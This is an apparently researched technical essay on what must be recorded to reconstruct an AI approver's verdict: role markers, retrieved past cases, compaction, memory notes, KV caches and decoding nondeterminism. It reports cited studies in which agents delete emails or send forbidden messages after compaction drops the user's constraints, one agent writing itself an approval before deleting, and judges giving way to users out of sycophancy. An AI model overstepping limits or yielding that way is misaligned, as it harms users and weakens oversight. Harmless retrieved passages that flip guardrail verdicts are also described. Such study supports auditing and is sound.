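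Saying who wrote the code had little effect. Khullar and colleagues left the code in the user's turn and added a sentence attributing it to the model itself or to another model. A model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. A note in the record that "the agent proposed this action" therefore cannot replace the role marker.

Claude Code and Codex give the action to a separate reviewer. A simpler system might instead ask the agent, in the same conversation, whether the payment it has proposed is safe to send. This arrangement is the most exposed, but it is easy to build and cheaper to run because the server can reuse its work on the earlier tokens.

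A model doesn't always stick to its earlier answer. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, gave models 15 appeal cases on which the real judges had disagreed. After a model decided a case, they presented an argument for the other side, either on its own or in a conversation that included the model's first answer. When that answer was visible, the four Claude configurations they tested changed their position more often, by 31 to 59 percentage points, while the four GPT configurations changed theirs less often. Suttle and Lillis attributed the Claude result to sycophancy, a tendency to give way to the user. Unlike in Khullar's experiment, the user openly argued against the model's answer, which may explain why the effect was the opposite.

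The direction of the effect varies with the model and the situation, so an investigator can't correct for a missing role marker later. The record has to include the role markers. Suppose the purchasing agent checked its own proposal to pay the 48,000 euros, and the investigator pastes the text of that check into a new chat. The proposal is now in the user's turn, where the model may well judge it more strictly. If the rerun denies the payment, the original approval will look like a fluke, even though the model would have approved the payment nearly every time in the original format.

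### Documents and tool outputs

In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) directly tested approve-or-deny decisions. A model received a written policy, a customer's request and three similar past cases from a lookup tool. The policies paraphrased nine real ones, including refund rules, warranties and travel insurance. The researchers wrote 310 requests and kept the 65 close calls, which their main model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, approved in some of four trial runs and denied in others.

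One customer wants a refund from Steam, an online games shop, for a game bought nine days earlier and played for three hours. An update had removed the cooperative mode that the shop advertised. The policy guarantees refunds only for games played for less than two hours, but allows discretion beyond that. DeepSeek approved the refund in none of six runs when the three past cases in its input ended with "Decision: DENY", and in all six when the same cases ended with "Decision: APPROVE".

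Yao and colleagues changed the recorded decisions and the facts of the past cases separately. Across the 65 requests, DeepSeek's approval rates were:

| Decision recorded in the past cases | Past cases whose facts support approval | Past cases whose facts support denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Changing the recorded decisions from deny to approve raised approvals by 41.7 points on average. But past cases that deserved approval made the model less likely to approve the new request, by 26.2 points when no decisions were shown, possibly because three hours of play looks worse next to three customers who played for less than two. Both effects were somewhat smaller in GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model.

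The facts had about as large an effect on requests that human annotators would have approved as on those they would have denied, so they don't seem to correct the verdict towards the right answer. Correctly decided past cases also lowered approvals, even when those cases were approvals. DeepSeek approved 55.1 percent of requests without past cases, 44.1 percent when shown correct approvals and 28.7 percent when shown correct denials. A reader who saw only that the agent "consulted similar cases" could easily get the direction of the effect wrong.

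The decisions recorded in past cases matter much less when those cases are not near-copies of the request. In a separate run, the past cases matched another request under the same policy. The effect of their recorded decisions on the close calls fell from 42.7 to 9.0 points, while the effect of the facts remained large. On requests that had not been close calls in the trial runs, the recorded decisions had an effect of only 4.0 points, at the edge of what chance could produce.

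In a further experiment with invented policies, Yao and colleagues varied where the past cases appeared in the input. The recorded decisions moved approvals by 43.4 points when the cases were in a user's turn, 46.3 in an assistant's turn and 40.8 in a tool result. These differences were small enough to be chance, although the experiment could have missed a real difference of about ten points. The role marker may therefore matter more for the action under review than for the reference material around it.

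Documents can change a verdict even when they contain no decisions. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) studied guardrails, which are models that label a user's request or a chatbot's reply as safe or unsafe. They took 6,795 harmful requests and added five harmless Wikipedia passages to each. The passages changed an average of 10.9 percent of the verdicts on requests across five guardrails, ranging from 3 to 24 percent. Because every request was harmful, "unsafe" was always the right verdict, and 72 percent of the changes were from right to wrong. Verdicts on replies changed in 8.4 percent of cases. These rates are not adjusted for verdicts that might change when the same input is rerun.

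A single passage caused most of the changes in verdict, and using up to ten added few more. When She and colleagues replaced the retrieved passages with random ones, four of the five guardrails changed their verdicts on replies slightly less often. On requests, some guardrails changed their verdicts more often and others less often. An investigator therefore can't assume a retrieved passage was harmless just because it was off topic.

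The order of the material also matters, at least when a model has to weigh two sides. Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments in the appeal cases, and between 11 and 58 percent of the results changed, depending on the model. Some of these changes are rerun noise. With no arguments to read, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at its higher reasoning setting gave its usual answer 97 percent of the time, so two runs would disagree in at most about 6 percent of cases. Reversing the order changed 18 percent of its results, clearly more than rerun noise would. Gemini 3.1 Pro at the same setting gave its usual answer 92 percent of the time, which allows up to about 15 percent disagreement, so the 11 percent of its results that changed may all be noise. These cases also require a choice between two parties, which is closer to pairwise judging than to approving a payment.

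Harnesses often truncate long documents, which changes how much text the approver receives and where the important sentence appears. The nearest evidence comes from *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026), in which judges scored how similar two documents were after one sentence had changed. The scores depended on the sentence's position, the document's length and the surrounding text, even in documents of five sentences or fewer. Unrelated surrounding text raised the scores. Because the judges scored similarity and did not decide approvals, the results show only that trimming a contract could affect a verdict even if the important clause remains.

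### Why a link is not enough

If three short lines in a tool result can decide a refund, the record must include those lines. Many records contain only a link to the document, or the name of the lookup and the search terms, on the assumption that someone can fetch the material again.

Suppose the record of the invoice decision links to the contract. On the day of the approval, the contract let the supplier name a new bank account on any invoice. A week later, a company lawyer added a clause requiring a phone call before the first payment to a new account. The investigator follows the link, finds the clause and wrongly concludes that the approver ignored it. If the lawyer had instead removed such a clause after the approver ignored it, the approver would seem to have done nothing wrong. A stored hash of the original contract would reveal the edit but not the old wording.

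Repeating a lookup can give a misleading result even if nobody edits anything. In the invoice case, the account had no previous payments, a warning sign that should have prevented the approval. Because the approver allowed the payment, the bank-details lookup now shows one previous payment of 48,000 euros, and the warning sign is gone.

Correcting past cases causes a similar problem. When Yao and colleagues reversed a random quarter of the decisions in a store of past cases, DeepSeek's verdicts moved toward the errors by an average of 15.7 points. When they reversed the cases that the search was most likely to return, the shift was 42.2 points. A company that finds such errors will correct them, so an investigator who later repeats the search will get the corrected decisions instead of the errors that caused the bad verdict.

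It is safer to store the text exactly as the harness passed it to the approver, in its original position and order, than to store only a link to the source document. Some document systems give every version a permanent link, which preserves the wording for as long as the system keeps that version. But an approver rarely receives a whole document. The harness may convert a PDF to text, select and trim a few passages, and put them in some order. To recover the input from the original file, an investigator would need the same conversion and search software with the same settings. The link should still be kept next to the stored text as evidence of where it came from.

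Yao and colleagues published the prompts as they sent them, along with the addresses of the policy pages and the date they read them, 22 October 2026. If Steam changes its refund page, readers can still see the six rules that DeepSeek applied. The addresses alone would not have been enough, because the models received paraphrases that didn't appear on any of those pages.

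## What happens to earlier turns before the model reads them?

A harness may also change the conversation itself before the approver receives it. Context windows are limited, and models reason less well as their input grows, so in a long session the harness shortens the history by cutting text or replacing it with a summary. It may also add notes from earlier sessions. The server may reuse its work on earlier tokens instead of processing them again.

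Many agents keep the full history in storage but stop sending it to the model. In an example from *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), using Claude Fable 5 to summarize an 800,000-token history in 100,000 tokens costs about $13 and takes about 26 minutes, which is far too slow and expensive to repeat for every request. Codex, Claude Code and similar agents therefore write a summary only when the history reaches a threshold, and continue from there. The next compaction starts from that summary, so anything the first one dropped stays missing from the model's input unless someone mentions it again.

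### Truncation

The simplest way to shorten a history is to delete parts of it by rule. Some harnesses keep only the most recent messages, some drop messages from the middle, and some delete individual tokens that carry little information.

Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a rule developers can use to clear old tool results. By default, once a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, the server clears the oldest results and keeps the three most recent. It leaves the tool calls in place and replaces each cleared result with a placeholder. If this happened in the invoice case, the approver could see that the agent had looked up the bank details, but not that the account was new.

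Because the server makes these cuts, the customer's machine still holds the full history. A copy of the customer's request would therefore contain a bank-details result that the model never received. The server's response reports how much was cleared, for example eight tool results totalling 50,000 tokens, but not which results. The server clears the oldest results first, so an investigator could use the number cleared, the settings and the full history to work out which ones the model didn't receive. A harness that saves only the verdict from the response loses that number.

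### Compaction

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, set out the process formally. H is the history so far, ℓ(H) is its length in tokens, and L_max is the model's limit. Compaction starts when

ℓ(H) ≥ α L_max

where α is a fraction that the harness's developers choose. A compactor C turns H into a much shorter text, C(H), which replaces H from then on. When the next message x arrives, the model's response is M(C(H) ⊕ x) instead of M(H ⊕ x), where ⊕ means joining two texts. The compactor is usually a language model with an instruction to summarise.

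Wang and colleagues define side constraints as user instructions that govern how the system carries out a task and that stay in force for later turns. If a user asks the system to tell a colleague they will be late, and to show them every draft before sending it, the second instruction is a side constraint. The manager's hold on payments to new accounts is another. Compactors focus on the goal, progress and next steps, so their summaries can leave out side constraints.

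In February 2026, a user reported that an OpenClaw agent had begun deleting her emails after compaction. Wang and colleagues tested a similar situation by giving an agent an inbox of 460 emails and asking it to suggest deletions, adding "don't act until I tell you to". The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it. A scripted user then told the agent to continue but never authorised a deletion.

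The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions. The 100 sessions came from only 20 summaries, each continued with five different phrases such as "Keep going", so the result is less certain than it would be with 100 separate summaries. Five of the 20 summaries kept the constraint. The agent deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions that continued from those five, and in 28 of the 75 that continued from summaries that had lost the constraint.

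A summary can also add a request the user didn't make. In one session, the user asked for suggestions, but the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. Anyone reading that summary would think the user had asked for the deletions.

When the scripted user repeated the constraint immediately after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In one of those sessions, the agent itself wrote a statement resembling an approval and then deleted an email. Finding an instruction in the input therefore doesn't show that the model followed it.

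### How much survives depends on the compactor

In a larger test, Wang and colleagues added one of 15 constraints to the first user message of a long history, then compacted the history. GPT-5.4 judged whether the constraint was still in the result, and a human annotator agreed with its judgment in all 50 cases the annotator checked. On average, 17 percent of the constraints survived.

| Compactor | Tool use | Research | Chat |
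|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the last five turns | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LLMLingua-2, which deletes individual tokens | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic's prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic's prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
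| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The average is a poor guide to any one system. It is the mean of the 24 figures in the table, and it would be 6 percent without GPT-5.4-mini, which worked on longer histories in fewer trials. The Pi prompt, which OpenClaw uses, has a heading for constraints and preferences, but the Anthropic prompt in the test does not. Even with the Pi prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept nearly every constraint in the research histories but almost none in the chats.

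The chat results may be unusually bad because Wang and colleagues made each long chat by joining about 128 separate conversations. But no compactor kept more than 28.6 percent of the 126 real constraints that the researchers took from problem reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

Retention also depends on a constraint's position and the history's length. In the tool-use histories, gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt kept 36 percent of the constraints from the first user message, 57 percent from the middle and 80 percent from the last. Retention was about 90 percent in histories of 10,000 tokens and fell as the histories grew, while the summaries stayed well under 1,000 tokens.

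The manager's instruction to hold new accounts could easily come early enough to be lost when the harness compacts the history. Suppose the manager gives it on Monday morning, and the purchasing agent works through two hundred invoices before reaching the one for 48,000 euros. By then the harness has reduced the history to a list of paid and unpaid invoices. If it builds the approver's input from that list, the input will show that a payment is due but not that the manager wanted new accounts held. An investigator with only the session transcript would see the instruction there and blame the approver for an error made in compaction.

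A rule is much safer from compaction in the system prompt. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents a rule, such as sending no email outside the company, and later asked for something that the rule forbade. None of seven models broke the rule with the full history, but they broke it in 30 percent of runs after one compaction. In a smaller test with three models, compaction made no difference when the rule was in the system message, which the harness preserved. Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the rule was a user's instruction, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it was in a tool output. The payment policy in the approver's system prompt would therefore probably survive a compaction that removed the manager's hold.

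Some compactors preserve more than the system message. The one in Inspect, a testing tool from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also keeps the input messages and summarises only the conversation that follows.

Chen also tested whether the missing rule caused the violations. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60 percent of runs when the summary omitted it, and in none when Chen put it back into the same summary. In the inbox experiment, by contrast, a few deletions happened despite the constraint. The tasks may explain the difference, since Chen asked for a single action, while the inbox agent worked through hundreds of emails.

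The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. When GLM-5.1 wrote the summaries, violations stayed between 7 and 13 percent for all three models that Chen tried as agents. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote them, violations ranged from 33 to 93 percent. A record that names only the approver's model therefore omits a major influence on the verdict. The record should also include the model and prompt used to write the summary, because that model can differ from the approver's. Anthropic, for example, lets developers choose a cheaper model to write summaries.

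Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, so the violation rates are probably higher than they would be in a harness that allowed longer ones. When Chen raised the limit from 15 words to 300, the share of rules that survived rose from 23 to 88 percent, and violations fell from 28 to 7 percent. But losses build up over a long session. In a separate test, violations rose from zero to 78 percent over four rounds of compaction.

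### Why a better summary is only a partial answer

A compactor must choose what to keep before anyone knows what the approver will judge. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that this problem is equivalent to one-way communication, a standard problem in computer science. One person sees the history and sends a single message of at most B bits to a second person, who must use only that message to answer a question the first person never heard. The shortest summary that keeps the error rate below a given level is exactly as long as the shortest message that does so.

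A summary can't easily preserve whether the company has paid a particular account before, because it has to grow with the number of accounts. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service a list of 15,000 items and told it that later questions would only be about whether an item was on the list. The answers based on its summary were close to random guesses. A Bloom filter, a compact data structure designed for such questions, made far fewer errors at the same size. For the invoice, the harness would do better to repeat the bank-details lookup just before the decision than to rely on a summary of the accounts.

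Constraints are easier to protect because they are few and short. Wang and colleagues propose storing them separately. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message as it arrives and records each instruction that is meant to last in a registry, as one sentence with a short supporting quotation. The harness appends the registry to every summary. This method kept between 90 and 95 percent of the constraints. In a two-choice test of whether a model would respect the constraint, the share of correct answers rose from about 54 percent to between 93 and 96 percent. Telling the compactor to preserve all constraints was less effective, and in chat histories, two models given that instruction kept only 25 and 38 percent.

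Part of the improvement comes from putting the constraints near the end of the input. In the tool-use histories, gpt-oss-120b chose the correct answer 65 percent of the time when it received the full history with the constraint in the first user message, and 46 percent of the time without the constraint. When the constraint came after the summary, it chose correctly about 98 percent of the time. So the manager's hold may have had little effect even if it was in the approver's input, 100,000 tokens earlier.

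The registry draws only on users' messages, so it would miss a condition in the supplier's contract. The published procedure adds constraints and removes duplicates but has no step for cancelling a constraint, so a hold the manager has lifted could stay in the approver's input. A record of the decision therefore needs to include the registry as it stood at the time.

### Notes from earlier sessions

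Many agents also have memory that persists across sessions. A model turns past conversations into short notes, a process called consolidation, and the harness later retrieves the notes that seem relevant. An approver can therefore receive a sentence whose source is not in the current session's transcript.

In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether consolidation preserves the limits on how an agent may use a claim. In one example, an agent with the note "The user lives in Seattle" may update the user's profile if the user said so, but should not if the claim came from someone else and the user never confirmed it. They wrote 350 pairs of histories in which the same claim came from an authorised source in one history and an unauthorised source in the other. They ran seven consolidation methods, each with seven models.

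In 48 of the 49 combinations, some notes implied more authority than the source had. The remaining combination avoided the problem only by leaving out all 350 unauthorised claims. On average, consolidation omitted 74 percent of these claims, kept 17.8 percent without their limits and 8.2 percent with them. About two thirds of the claims that reached memory had therefore lost their limits.

When agents received notes with no trace of a claim's source, they acted about as often without authorisation (50.3 percent of cases) as with it (49.4 percent). Naming the source in the note reduced unauthorised actions only to 40.5 percent. Adding a separate label that stated the claim's authority reduced them to 2.7 percent without reducing authorised actions. In a complete system where a model assigned the labels automatically, unauthorised actions fell from 16.9 percent to zero, and the agent completed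 as many authorised tasks as before.

The labels in this test marked users' statements as authorised and tool outputs as unendorsed. A company would need finer distinctions, because the result of a bank-details lookup deserves more trust than a supplier's email, yet both may reach the purchasing agent as tool outputs.

Consolidation can also make a claim sound more certain. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) describes how consolidation rewrites a casual, hedged remark as a confident, dated statement. Suppose the supplier wrote that its new account "should be confirmed by now", and the agent's memory turned this into "New account confirmed, 3 March". Neither the approver nor an investigator could tell from the rewritten sentence that the claim came from the supplier.

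The record therefore needs the text and origin of each note that the harness retrieved. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, defines an entry's provenance as its source, its timestamp and the transformation that produced it. The timestamp matters because an old summary can override newer evidence if the search ranks it higher. Ding and colleagues also warn that consolidation can delete an exact identifier that a later action needs. For an invoice, that could be the account number.

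Developers can set up an automatic warning that tells Claude to save important information to its memory files when a conversation nears the point where Anthropic's server will clear old tool results. The warning becomes part of the input. Later in the session, Claude may see only its own note about a cleared result, even though the customer's history contains the original.

### The KV cache

As a language model processes a token, each of its layers computes two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, which the model uses when it processes later tokens. The server can store them in a KV cache, so it only has to process the new tokens when the conversation continues. Normally, the earlier tokens determine the contents of the cache, apart from small rounding differences, so a record of the tokens is enough to document the input.

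If the application changes the conversation history but the session keeps its old cache, the history no longer matches the input the model uses. Suppose an agent tries one approach to a task, and the application rejects it and rolls the conversation back to an earlier point. The rejected text disappears from the application's history, but if the session continues with the cache from before the rollback, the model still computes its next answer from that text.

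Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, measured the effect on seven open-weight models. Each model had to choose who should receive a document, and the discarded text had named someone other than the approved recipient. Zhang and Yang ran 63 such cases with both the old cache and a cache rebuilt from the remaining conversation, feeding the model exactly the same tokens at the moment of decision. The model chose the wrong recipient in 25 cases with the old cache and in none with the rebuilt one.

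The old cache had the same effect as putting the discarded text back into the prompt. To test whether the text or the cache's greater length caused the errors, Zhang and Yang replaced only the wrong recipient's name with neutral words, keeping the length the same, and all 25 errors disappeared. Two models chose the wrong recipient in all nine of their cases and three never did, so the overall figure does not estimate how often this happens in practice.

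In the formula from the first section, the log contains c, but the model computed P(· | c′), where c′ still includes the discarded text. Every message in the log is correct, but the session's state is wrong. An investigator who reran the decision from the log would get the verdict for c and might dismiss the original verdict as random variation.

The fault arises only in sessions that keep a handle to their cache (a reference to that specific stored state) across a rollback. Many servers instead find reusable work by matching the exact tokens at the start of each new request, which can't bring back text that the request no longer contains. Zhang and Yang list the hidden caches of commercial providers as unknown, so their results are no reason to suspect any particular hosted approver.

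A company that runs its own model can rebuild the cache after each rollback, which makes the tokens a sufficient record again. Otherwise, the record would need a hash of the tokens from which the server built the cache, or at least a count of them. In the main test, the old cache covered more tokens than the remaining conversation contained, so a count would have revealed the mismatch.

### The history, the summary or both?

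Reviewers need the summary in the record to understand a decision, because that is what the approver received. They also need that specific summary to rerun the decision, because compacting the history again might produce one that includes the manager's hold.

To trace a lost hold, an investigator needs both the summary and the original history. The history shows that the manager imposed the hold, and comparing it with the summary shows that the compactor dropped it. If the harness compacted the session several times, the investigator also needs each earlier summary, because the first compaction may have dropped the hold, leaving it out of the input to later ones.

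The customer's request may not show which turns the summary replaced. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a mode in which the customer keeps adding messages as usual and the server drops everything before the latest summary. The request can therefore still contain the manager's message in full after the model has stopped receiving it. Developers can also keep the most recent turns word for word, so the record has to mark where the summary ends and the original conversation resumes.

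OpenAI's compaction service returns the summary as an encrypted item, which OpenAI describes as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". A company can store the item and send it back in a rerun, but can't read it to check whether it contains the hold. This makes the readable history more important, although it shows only what went into the summary.

How much stays readable depends on the version of the service. According to OpenAI's documentation from early 2026, quoted in a forum thread titled *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, the service kept all user messages word for word and encrypted the rest. Under that design, the manager's message would stay readable, but the bank-details result would not. The current documentation says only that the output can include items from before the compaction.

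OpenAI also tells developers that they can drop everything before the latest encrypted item to keep requests small and fast. If a company's only record is the list of messages it sends, doing this would delete the readable history before that item, and the company can't read the encrypted item itself.

A log that reports each compaction may still lack the summary. Agent Client Protocol's *session compaction* proposes a standard for how agents report compaction to the programs that display their work. It advises agents to omit a summary that is encrypted or could reveal context the user couldn't otherwise see. The log would then show when the compaction happened, but an investigator would have to ask whoever runs the agent for the summary.

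## Do sampling settings, model version and hardware belong to the input?

An approver can receive the same tokens twice and return different verdicts. In Hydari and Iqbal's formula, the difference can come from the model, the decoder's settings, the random state or the numerical environment. Whether any of these should count as input depends partly on how much it can affect the verdict.

### How the decoder draws a verdict

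Suppose the approver in the invoice case has to answer with one word, and only two tokens have a realistic chance: "approve", with a score of 2.0, and "deny", with a score of 1.9. With two candidates, the temperature formula simplifies to

P(approve) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2.0 − 1.9) / T))

Only the gap between the scores matters, and the temperature T divides it.

| Temperature | Chance of approval | Chance that two runs disagree |
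|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 49.9% |
| 0.2 | 62.2% | 47.0% |
| 0.05 | 88.1% | 21.0% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so the decoder takes the token with the highest score instead. It then picks "Approve" every time, unless the gap between the scores is so small that rounding reverses it.

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 hardly improves consistency here because the two scores are so close. If the gap were 3 instead of 0.1, the approver would approve 95 percent of the time at temperature 1 and practically always at 0.2. A temperature of zero doesn't make the model more confident either, because the scores are still 2.0 and 1.9 and the decoder simply always picks the higher one.

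Other sampling settings can matter as much as temperature. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than p. If "approve" has a probability of 52.5 percent and top-p is 0.5, "approve" passes the threshold on its own, so the decoder discards "deny" and approves every time, even at temperature 1. An investigator whose record included the temperature but not the top-p value would expect nearly half of the reruns to end in denial.

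A seed fixes the starting state of the random number generator, so the decoder makes the same draw again, but it doesn't fix the scores. If the draw is 0.51 and "approve" covers the interval from 0 to 0.525, the verdict is approval. If a small numerical change moves the upper end of that interval to 0.505, the same draw gives a denial.

### How an early token changes the verdict

Many approvers write out some reasoning before the verdict, and each token of it joins the context for the next. Suppose the first noun in the reasoning is "contract" 55 percent of the time and "account" 45 percent of the time. If the approver starts with the contract, it finds the amount and the delivery in order and approves in 90 percent of runs. If it starts with the account, it soon reaches the manager's hold on new accounts and approves in only 20 percent. The overall chance of approval is

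0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.585

The reasoning a model writes before its verdict usually settles it. After three sentences about a new account and a hold, "deny" might have a probability of 99 percent. Someone who saw only that number would think the denial was nearly certain from the start, even though the original input leads to approval more often than not.

Hydari and Iqbal point out that in an agent, a different token can also lead to a different tool call. This matters for approvers that can look things up, such as Codex's reviewer. An early token may determine whether the reviewer opens a file, so two runs that start with the same input can have different inputs by the time they reach a verdict.

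### Why temperature zero does not guarantee repetition

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model's scores come from a huge number of long sums.

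*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports that a server gets exactly the same numbers when it processes exactly the same set of requests again. According to the paper, the usual calculations for generating text don't depend on which core of a graphics chip (GPU) finishes first, so the common explanation that outputs vary because the cores finish in an unpredictable order is mostly wrong.

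The variation comes from how many requests the server processes together. A server groups several customers' requests into a batch because this uses the chip more efficiently. When the batch is large, each core can do a whole sum by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum across several cores and add up the partial results. This changes the order of the additions, which changes the rounding. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a customer can't see or control.

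Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City", and the answers diverged further after that. If the model had been deciding an approval and had given its verdict within the first 102 tokens, all 1,000 verdicts would have been the same.

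The remedy is to make the calculation batch-invariant, which means that the order of additions for one request stays the same whatever else the server is processing. For example, to combine information from 1,000 earlier tokens, a typical program divides them into equal parts and chooses the number of parts to keep the chip busy. The batch-invariant version instead fixes the size of the parts at, say, 256 tokens, which gives three full parts and a last part of 232. The order must also not depend on how many of those tokens are already in the KV cache. With these changes, all 1,000 answers were identical.

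Making answers repeatable slows the server down. On a smaller model, a standard server took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds and an improved one 42, about 60 percent longer than the standard server. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers then built the method into SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, report that such later systems have reduced the slowdown but not removed it. Another approach, calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, makes the rounding errors smaller but doubles the memory the model's weights take up.

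Even with batch invariance, a different type of GPU or software version can give different numbers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the batch size, the number of GPUs and the GPU version can each change a model's responses. The problem is worst in reasoning models, where a small rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought.

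### Which tokens rounding can change

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how rounding affects the probabilities themselves. They tested four open-weight models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on four types of chip. They ran each test question through the model 50 times, in batches with other, randomly chosen questions, and compared the probabilities up to the point where the answers first diverged.

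About 90 percent of the token probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points over the 50 runs, and only about 1 percent varied by as much as 5 points. The noticeable changes were mostly in tokens with probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8. Larger batches increased the variation, but the model and the type of chip had little effect on its size.

The concentration follows from the way scores become probabilities. With two candidate tokens at temperature 1, a small change δ in the gap between their scores changes the probability p by about

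p (1 − p) δ

If δ is 0.1, a probability of 0.5 moves by 2.5 percentage points, but a probability of 0.99 moves by only 0.1 percentage points. Fu and colleagues checked the scores directly and found that they varied by similar amounts at all probability levels.

A change in probability may not change the verdict. At temperature zero, the verdict switches from "approve" to "deny" only if the probability of "approve" falls below that of "deny". If the invoice's probability of approval varied between 50 and 55 percent, it would just reach the halfway mark, while an approval at 75 percent would be safe from a variation of that size. When the decoder samples with a fixed seed, rounding changes the verdict only if the random draw falls in the small range of values that the shift has reassigned from one token to the other.

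Rounding is therefore unlikely to change a one-word verdict unless the decision is very close. It is more likely to change a long chain of reasoning, because any of the many tokens might be nearly tied with an alternative. The experiments used fairly small models, each on a single chip. Large commercial models run on many chips, which may add further variation.

### What happens when judges repeat themselves

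Yagubyan had two small OpenAI models compare pairs of answers to 29 questions, 50 times per question at temperature 1. Yagubyan calls the share of runs that disagreed with a question's most common verdict its flip rate. The average flip rate was 13.6 percent. The median question had a flip rate of 4 percent with one judge and 6 percent with the other, but for each judge 28 percent of questions had flip rates above 20 percent. One question reached 56 percent, which was possible only because the judge could also declare a tie.

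The flip rate can't be compared directly with Yorke's test-retest disagreement of 21.2 percent, because Yagubyan compared each run with the majority, while Yorke compared one run with another. If one run in ten differs from the majority, two runs picked at random disagree 18 percent of the time.

At temperature zero, the average flip rate fell to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to effects on OpenAI's servers, such as rounding and batching. But the comparisons also shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, so a judge that favours whichever answer comes first would change its verdict even on a perfectly repeatable server. The figures therefore probably overstate how often these judges give different verdicts on identical input.

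Two other experiments seem to give conflicting results on the effect of temperature. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) rewrote chatbot responses into seven graded levels of sycophancy and had a model score them at three temperatures. The variance of the scores for a single response grew about tenfold across those temperatures. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that their measure of a judge's instability hardly changed with temperature.

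The two groups measured different things. Feng and Wang's group measured how often a judge failed to reverse its verdict when the two answers swapped places, and averaged this rate over 650 questions with 15 pairs of answers each. A consistent bias towards the first answer raises this rate at any temperature. Averaging also hides changes in individual verdicts, as it did in Yorke's overall scores.

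Bohacek's group found that the scores for single responses spread out, while in the same data the correlation between the average score and the intended level of sycophancy stayed at about 0.88. A company that wants to know whether its approver is too lenient overall may therefore not need to worry much about temperature, but an investigator with one disputed payment does, because the investigator has to account for the spread in that single case.

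### What the customer of a hosted model cannot record

A company that runs its own model can record the weights, the software version, the chip and even the batch size. With a hosted model, the provider controls several of these factors.

| Hidden factor | How it can change a verdict | What the customer can record instead |
|---|---|---|
| Updates behind an unchanged model name | The weights or the serving software differ | The exact model name, a dated version if there is one, and the time |
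| Routing between servers | Chips or settings differ, or one server is faulty | The platform, the region and the request's identifier |
| Instructions that the provider adds | The rendered input contains extra text | The provider's count of input tokens, to compare with the customer's own |
| Hidden reasoning | The verdict follows from text the customer never sees | A summary or a token count, if the provider returns one |

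Hidden reasoning is the hardest of these to investigate. In the invoice example, the choice between "contract" and "account" largely determined the outcome. If the provider withholds the reasoning, the customer can store every token it sent and still not know which word the approver produced.

Some providers have given customers partial help in reproducing outputs. Joshi and colleagues, citing OpenAI's documentation from 2024, describe a seed that customers could set and a "system fingerprint" that OpenAI returned with each response so they could track changes on its side. OpenAI promised only "mostly consistent" outputs. If the fingerprint differs between the original decision and the rerun, the investigator knows that the conditions have changed. A matching fingerprint is weaker evidence that they stayed the same, because the batch can still differ. Interfaces vary between providers and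 over time, so a company has to check what its provider currently returns and store it with each verdict.

Faults on the provider's side can change outputs far more than rounding does. In August and September 2025, three of them overlapped at Anthropic, as InfoQ (2025) reported from the company's postmortem:

- A routing error affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August.
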